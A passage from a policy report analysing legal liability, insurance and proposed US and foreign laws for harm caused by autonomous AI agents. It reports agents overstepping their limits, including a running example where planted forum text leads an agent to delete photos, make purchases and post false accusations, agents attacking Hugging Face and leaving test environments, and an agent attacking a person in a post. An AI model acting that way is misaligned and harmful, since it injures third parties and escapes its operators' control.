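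In the Davos case, the agent's goal was authorised, but the sponsorship it used to pursue that goal was not. Yao would let the court hold the developer liable if the agent could agree to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given it blanket authority to pay would share the blame.

None of Yao's four cases involves planted instructions, but the questions still apply. The log in the running example would show that the deletion followed from a stranger's post, with no link back to the errands, so this looks like drift. The purchase is harder to classify because buying things is an errand. All four acts were risky in Yao's sense, and the agent took them without confirmation, so they would fail the "Reasonable Agent" standard. That standard requires developers to build in confirmation before risky acts, signals of uncertainty, regular checks against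 the user's goals, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Switching on an autonomous mode could increase the user's share of the blame, but it wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent then published false accusations.

Yao concedes that the party most likely to be sued often controls the log, and proposes letting courts hold missing or doctored records against whoever controlled them. That should work against a company that runs agents on its own servers. It works badly for OpenClaw, because the operator keeps the log but the developer may be liable under the theory. An operator would then have a reason to edit the log to show drift.

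The contractor comparison also has a gap. Someone injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor even if they can't sue the client. Software can't be sued, so Yao substitutes the developer, but this helps the victim very little if the developer is a small non-profit. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds handle this problem better. The theory is also untested on decided cases, and Yao notes that users may habitually approve requests without reading them. In the economic example, that would mean paying $300 for a step that barely reduces the risk.

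### Harm from many agents at once

These theories are easiest to apply to one agent and one act. Suppose that 100 agents with different operators repeat the accusation in slightly different words, until one of them emails a summary to the accused person's employer. If the total loss is $50,000, each operator's equal share is $500, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. An operator with a 2% chance of owing $500 has an expected cost of $10 and won't spend $300 to avoid it.

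Mukherjee and Chang call this an "accountability chasm". In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was too general to show any intent to copy.

A court could treat the damage as one indivisible injury and let the victim collect full damages from any careless operator who can pay. That would compensate the victim, but it would be harsh on an operator whose agent repeated a single sentence. A court could instead divide the loss among model providers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug recover from its makers according to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company made the pills each mother took. That drug was the same whoever made it, but models differ in how well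 they resist planted text, so dividing the loss by market share would charge the safest provider at the same rate as the least safe.

The platform host is better placed than any single operator to notice the accusation spreading and to curb it, as Moltbook did with its spammers. Under the economic model, the duty should fall on the host if it can stop a false story more cheaply than 100 operators can. In the United States, Section 230 mostly prevents this.

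### What insurance could do, and why agents are hard to insure

Insurance could in principle solve the problem of the operator with $10,000. If the law required $50,000 of cover, the premium with the sandbox in place would be $500 a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer that could verify the confirmation step would charge only $150, so the operator would spend $300 on the step and save $350 on the premium. The total would fall to $550, the best result in the example, and the victim would receive full compensation.

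If the insurer can't check whether the operator takes the step, the premium stays at $500 and the operator skips it. Insurers call this moral hazard. Yao suggests basing premiums on logs and on a system's safeguards, with surcharges for agents that can drift without limits.

Li, writing for actuaries, says the risk is hard to price because audit trails are thin and agents are nondeterministic, so the same input can lead to different acts. The losses can also fall under different types of policy. In Li's examples, a claim falls under cyber insurance if an agent leaks its login details, and under errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes, if an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. If an agent on Moltbook tells another agent about its owner's clients, the claim could fall under either.

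Insurers also face the risk that many accidents happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators for $50,000 each and charges each one $1,000 a year, collecting $10 million. If each operator has an independent 2% chance of an accident each year, the insurer can expect about 200 claims and will rarely see more than 240. Now suppose instead that there is a 2% chance each year that one planted post or one bad model update causes all 10,000 agents to have accidents in the same week. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a bad year costs $500 million. Because many agents run on the same few models, some kinds of failure may be closer to the second case.

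### What insurers offer

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which rules out claims arising from any use of AI. An older policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a claim, and Yao cites commentary on a suit against Character.AI that treats such policies as a first source of cover.

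Others sell AI cover separately. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that malfunction. The same year the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a safety standard for agents together with insurance, and advertised limits of up to $50 million. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, as Yao notes. Insurers usually quote premiums individually, so there is little public evidence of how they price an agent's risk.

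These products are for businesses, which is a serious limitation because the operators most likely to be judgment-proof are private people. The policies do show that insurers consider some agent risks insurable, at least when a company has passed outside tests and the policy has a limit.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

*Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a prospectus, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic warned that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors what could go wrong, so the prospectus gives an unusual view of how a model provider assesses its own liability.

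According to the Free Press Journal's account, Anthropic said the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. So Anthropic isn't sure that its $240 limit for the operator in the running example will hold. In the prospectus, Anthropic also called it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they bind the person who deployed it. Li, by contrast, considers it beyond serious dispute that an agent's acts are attributed to its owner, and thinks only the pricing is open. Li is right that the software itself can't be liable, but an insurer also has to know which of its customers will be liable, and Anthropic's view that this is unsettled is closer to the state of the law.

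The public version of the document, filed on 26 October, went further on insurance, warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). This is the same problem as the $500 million year, on a far larger scale. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance already failed to fully cover a more familiar kind of claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities.

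A risk listed in a warning like this isn't necessarily likely, because companies list every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over one they left out. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Still, Anthropic has now told investors that an agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, so it would have trouble arguing in court that such harm was unforeseeable.

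### When no policy pays

Haykel's report describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. One would give developers immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and public disclosure. This might prevent some accidents, but people hurt in the remaining ones would get less compensation than they do now. The other is a no-fault fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame, as workers' compensation does for injuries on the job.

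A fund would suit the running example, where the attacker has vanished and the operator may have no money. But if it charged every agent the same levy, it would give nobody a reason to build a sandbox. It would still have to establish that an agent caused the loss and guard against false claims, such as one in which an operator and a friend blame an agent for photos that one of them deleted.

Until something of that kind exists, a private operator in the United States would have to look to home insurance. The standard policy covers liability for bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and the insurer would argue that digital photos aren't tangible. Some policies offer cover for defamation and invasion of privacy as an optional extra, which could cover claims over the accusation and perhaps the leak. Liability insurance doesn't cover the $3,000 order, because that is the operator's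 own debt.

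## Bills and official frameworks for agents

In the United States, someone harmed by a stranger's agent has no compensation fund to apply to, and the operator's home insurance may not cover the claim. Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from strict liability for developers to prison for executives whose agents hack other computers. None had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

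### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI will be safest if its creators are "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. According to Eastland, President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

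Existing law doesn't yet impose the rule Bessent described, because a victim must still prove a defect, carelessness or some other legal ground. Taken literally, his rule is closest to a Democratic draft that would make developers liable even when they took reasonable care. Courts may extend old rules to agents case by case, but that takes years, and settlements like the one in *Garcia* leave the main questions undecided.

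The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has become more active on agents. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool for its possible misuse by others. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that deceive consumers. Ferguson promised lawmakers in April that the FTC would use its existing powers (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

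At the Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and criticised people who describe agents as if they were human. He sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability. When somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks Congress should wait for evidence that product liability and consumer-protection law are insufficient. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, consumer data and agents that left their test environments.

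Ferguson's view matches the Ninth Circuit's treatment of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool. His view is less useful when the instruction didn't come from anyone who could be held responsible. In the running example, the operator asked the agent only to run errands and read forum posts, and an untraceable stranger asked for the rest.

An FTC case would also bring victims little money. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited the agency's power to recover money for consumers in court. An investigation could still improve record-keeping. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied.

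### A hacking law without the intent gap

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, broke with much of his party at a hearing he chaired on 30 September by calling agents "a product" whose makers should be responsible if they make it recklessly and it causes significant harm (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised competition with China, while Democrats on the subcommittee wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews.

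Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who warned the senators about the hacking statute's intent requirement, was more positive about civil law. He said state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support claims over agents, but he still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he is sponsoring with the Democrat Chris Murphy. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main provisions:

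- **Operators** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- **The US Attorney General and state attorneys general** could prosecute both groups, including for attempts and conspiracies.

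Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage.

Roll Call describes the standard differently, as reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. The difference matters because "should have known" usually means ordinary carelessness, and American law rarely imprisons people for that. Almost any strong coding model can find and exploit security flaws, so few developers could deny knowing that theirs could hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

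That would make the Hugging Face attack much easier to prosecute. A prosecutor would ask whether OpenAI had isolated its agents properly, instead of looking for someone at the company who intended the break-in. The bill would affect few private operators because they rarely know that an agent will hack something.

On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but Roll Call described it that same day as "upcoming".

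### Bills that would let victims sue developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. No other proposal in Congress deals as directly with third parties harmed by an agent whose developers took reasonable care.

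Much would depend on whose agent it is. Muse is clearly Meta's, but an OpenClaw agent combines a foundation's free harness, a company's model and the operator's instructions, so each party could say that another developed it.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would still require victims to prove something was wrong with the product. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims over defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. They would have four years from when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

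The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, even for personal use. Under this definition, an unpaid contributor to OpenClaw could be a developer. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the product, including a private operator. Deployers would share a developer's liability if they substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss them from the case if the developer was a party, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

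If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, however, the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed. Suppose a defect in a free model causes a $50,000 loss, and its foreign developer can't be sued in an American court. The deployer could owe the full $50,000 without having been careless, and would have only a claim for repayment against the developer. The rule gives the victim somebody to sue, but if the deployer has only $10,000, the other $40,000 would go unpaid.

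The AI LEAD Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI. A court could then disregard the model provider's $240 cap and perhaps the disclaimer in OpenClaw's licence. It is less clear whether the rule would cover indemnities, which shift a loss instead of limiting it.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a post in February 2026, could therefore try to use it if Congress passed it soon enough. He would still have to show a defect and find out which developer's model wrote the post.

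Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed similar liability rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reports that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. The draft covers property damage, physical injury, financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish. Including financial and reputational harm would help victims of AI agents, because agents often cause those kinds of harm. Blackburn hadn't formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote about it in March.

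Victims wouldn't have to describe a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This exception would remove one of the hardest steps in a claim against a model provider. But a provider would argue that a model's design can't be manifestly unreasonable if the model resists planted instructions about as well as its competitors do.

### Repealing Section 230

Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, from her Senate office, Blackburn argues that social media companies have designed endless scrolling and other features to addict children, and that nothing protects users from such features. She doesn't mention agent forums in making this argument, but the repeal would apply to them too.

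Without Section 230, courts would probably return to the CompuServe and Prodigy cases, under which a forum that moderated its posts risked more liability than one that didn't. The First Amendment would still require the person accused in a post to prove fault, so an early complaint to the host would become much more valuable. Hosts could respond by deleting any post that drew a complaint, including true ones.

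### Access for registered agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) deals more with the conflict between Amazon and Perplexity than with injured strangers. Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, says that agents with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" towards their users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first.

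Senator Warner's June draft would give users a right of delegation, which would let them authorise an agent to act for them on a large platform on the same terms as a person. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) gives the threshold for a large platform as 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months. Such a platform would have to maintain an interface for agents and give rivals' agents access equivalent to what its own agents get. It could set reasonable security standards, but it would have to explain any refusal of access, and the agent's provider could appeal.

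Agent providers would have to register with the FTC, protect user data, keep real-time records, follow users' instructions and avoid foreseeable harm. They couldn't use the data for advertising or transfer the agent's powers to someone else without specific permission. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the FTC could cancel a registration or seek civil penalties, including penalties calculated per user. Approved outside bodies could certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply unless the FTC rebutted that with evidence.

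None of this determines who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill doesn't specify when the booking binds the user, or how the user, hotel, platform and agent provider should share a loss caused by prompt injection. Its duty of loyalty is owed to the user, so it would do little for someone the agent falsely accuses.

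The bill also assumes that people get their agents from a company. A home-installed OpenClaw agent doesn't fit that assumption well, because the foundation supplies the code but the operator runs it. The bill doesn't cover agents that control the user's browser, which is how Perplexity's assistant reaches Amazon. It would instead give agents a separate way to access a platform, where the platform could check and revoke their permission.

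### Standards, safety rules and state law

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is meant to help companies know which agents are running on their networks. Gottheimer says nobody can now see these agents or verify who built them. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish standards for using agents securely. These would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

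The bill creates no right to compensation. It could still help a victim prove negligence, because courts often look at published standards when deciding what a careful company would have done. That would help more against a business than against someone running an agent at home.

Other proposals give powers to the government. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to slow or shut down dangerous models, Axios reported. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators call this a "duty of care", a term also used in negligence law, but having to give the commerce secretary proof wouldn't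 necessarily make a developer liable to compensate victims.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the largest of these drafts, the 269-page Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). In return, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

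This restriction probably wouldn't affect ordinary negligence law, which doesn't target AI. It is less clear whether it would block California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy, which applies to developers but concerns defences in court, not how companies build models. A new state law making model developers strictly liable would be much more likely to be blocked.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

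Blackburn's draft and the AI LEAD Act leave more state law in place. The AI LEAD Act overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states adopt stronger protections. Blackburn's draft preserves generally applicable law, which should include most negligence and defamation claims.

### Objections and replies

Scott and Ernst's worry about falling behind China is also an argument against broad developer liability. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply that the bill doesn't prescribe how companies must build their systems, and that it leaves room to innovate while giving developers a financial reason to make products safe (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*, one-page summary). Durbin's message was to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

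This answer is reasonable for Anthropic or Google, which can employ lawyers and raise prices, but it doesn't address volunteers who contribute code to a free harness. An exemption like the EU's for non-commercial open-source software would remove much of that objection, but it would also leave some victims with nobody solvent to sue.

Open-weight models raise a related problem, because a company that lets people download a model can't supervise what they do with it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models. They argue that open models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this, though his company sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones. The security firm Mindgard got the open model Kimi K3 to provide dangerous information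 about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which shows why he might worry.

Strict liability could have an effect similar to a ban on a company that earns nothing from its downloads, though none of the liability proposals is a ban. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by treating anyone who substantially modifies a model as a developer, so a person who removes a model's safeguards would also be liable. Foreign developers would have to name a representative in the United States who can receive lawsuits before they could deploy their systems there. This requirement would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

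Developers also complain about vague duties. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act does not define "manifestly unreasonable". Warner's bill would require the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", and the Hawley-Murphy bill requires "reasonable" safeguards. Ohm considers this flexibility a strength because it lets judges apply old principles to new technology. That defence is convincing for compensation claims, where negligence law has always worked this way. It is weaker for the Hawley-Murphy bill, because people should be able to tell in advance what conduct could send them to prison.

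### Official frameworks outside the United States

Governments elsewhere have mostly issued guidance for businesses. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, test and monitor the agent, train the people who use it, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions like deleting files. The framework is voluntary and doesn't create a claim for victims, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

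British regulators have taken a similar position under existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent that deals with consumers much as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The Information Commissioner's Office said in January that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or use agents. Neither statement gives much guidance on liability when a private person's agent harms a stranger.

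In a ruling publicised in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court considered a chatbot that had given a user wrong information about a university and then promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that an AI can't make a binding promise on its own and that this promise hadn't bound the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault, and the claim failed. The AI LEAD Act would instead classify AI systems as products.

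The EU has no separate liability law for agents. Its main change in 2026 is the product liability directive, which applies from 9 December, alongside the AI Act's duties for model providers.

### Which proposals would change the running example

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Who could enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Agent providers and large platforms | Loyalty and prudent care; fair access | FTC | Introduced; in a Senate committee |
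| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, for hacking | Knowledge for operators; reasonable safeguards for developers | US and state attorneys general; civil claims under the CFAA | Announced; reports differ on introduction |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm by their agents | Liable despite reasonable care | People harmed | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Defect, missing warning or broken warranty | US and state attorneys general; individuals | Introduced; not passed |
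| Trump America AI Act | Developers, some deployers, and platforms after the repeal of Section 230 | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Varies by title | Discussion draft when released in March |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Voluntary standards, except for some contractors | None for victims | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Large developers, to the government | Risk plans, incident reports and audits | Government | Discussion draft |
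| Singapore's framework | Nobody new | Voluntary limits and human approval | None under the framework | Published |

The person accused on the forum would gain most from the CLAIM Act, if its final text covers damage to reputation and treats the model provider as the agent's developer. They wouldn't have to show that the provider had been careless. Blackburn's draft expressly covers reputation but would probably still require proof of a defect for a strict liability claim. The draft would also let them sue the forum's host once the repeal of Section 230 took effect.

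Blackburn's draft could help a stranger whose private data an agent posted, because it covers both financial harm and psychological anguish. Under current American law, that person has trouble recovering damages for distress alone.

The operator would still owe the shop for the $3,000 purchase. But Blackburn's draft covers financial harm, which could let the operator sue the provider despite the rule against suing for purely financial losses. If the operator proved a defect and the court rejected the provider's $240 liability cap, the provider might have to pay up to $3,000. Warner's bill might instead have prevented the order. On a large enough platform, a registered agent would have limited permissions that the shop could check. A $200 limit would then protect the operator, as long as the agent used the official interface and not the operator's password.

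The friend could make a stronger claim over the deleted photos under the CLAIM Act or Blackburn's draft, though a court would still have to value the photos. Under the AI LEAD Act, the friend could sue the provider for a defective model or the OpenClaw Foundation for not including a deletion prompt. If the foundation were the only developer at fault and couldn't pay, the operator might have to pay instead.

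The Hawley-Murphy bill would probably change nothing here, because the agent used logins the operator had given it and didn't break into anything. The Stop Rogue AI Act and the Great American AI Act wouldn't give any of the victims a claim either.
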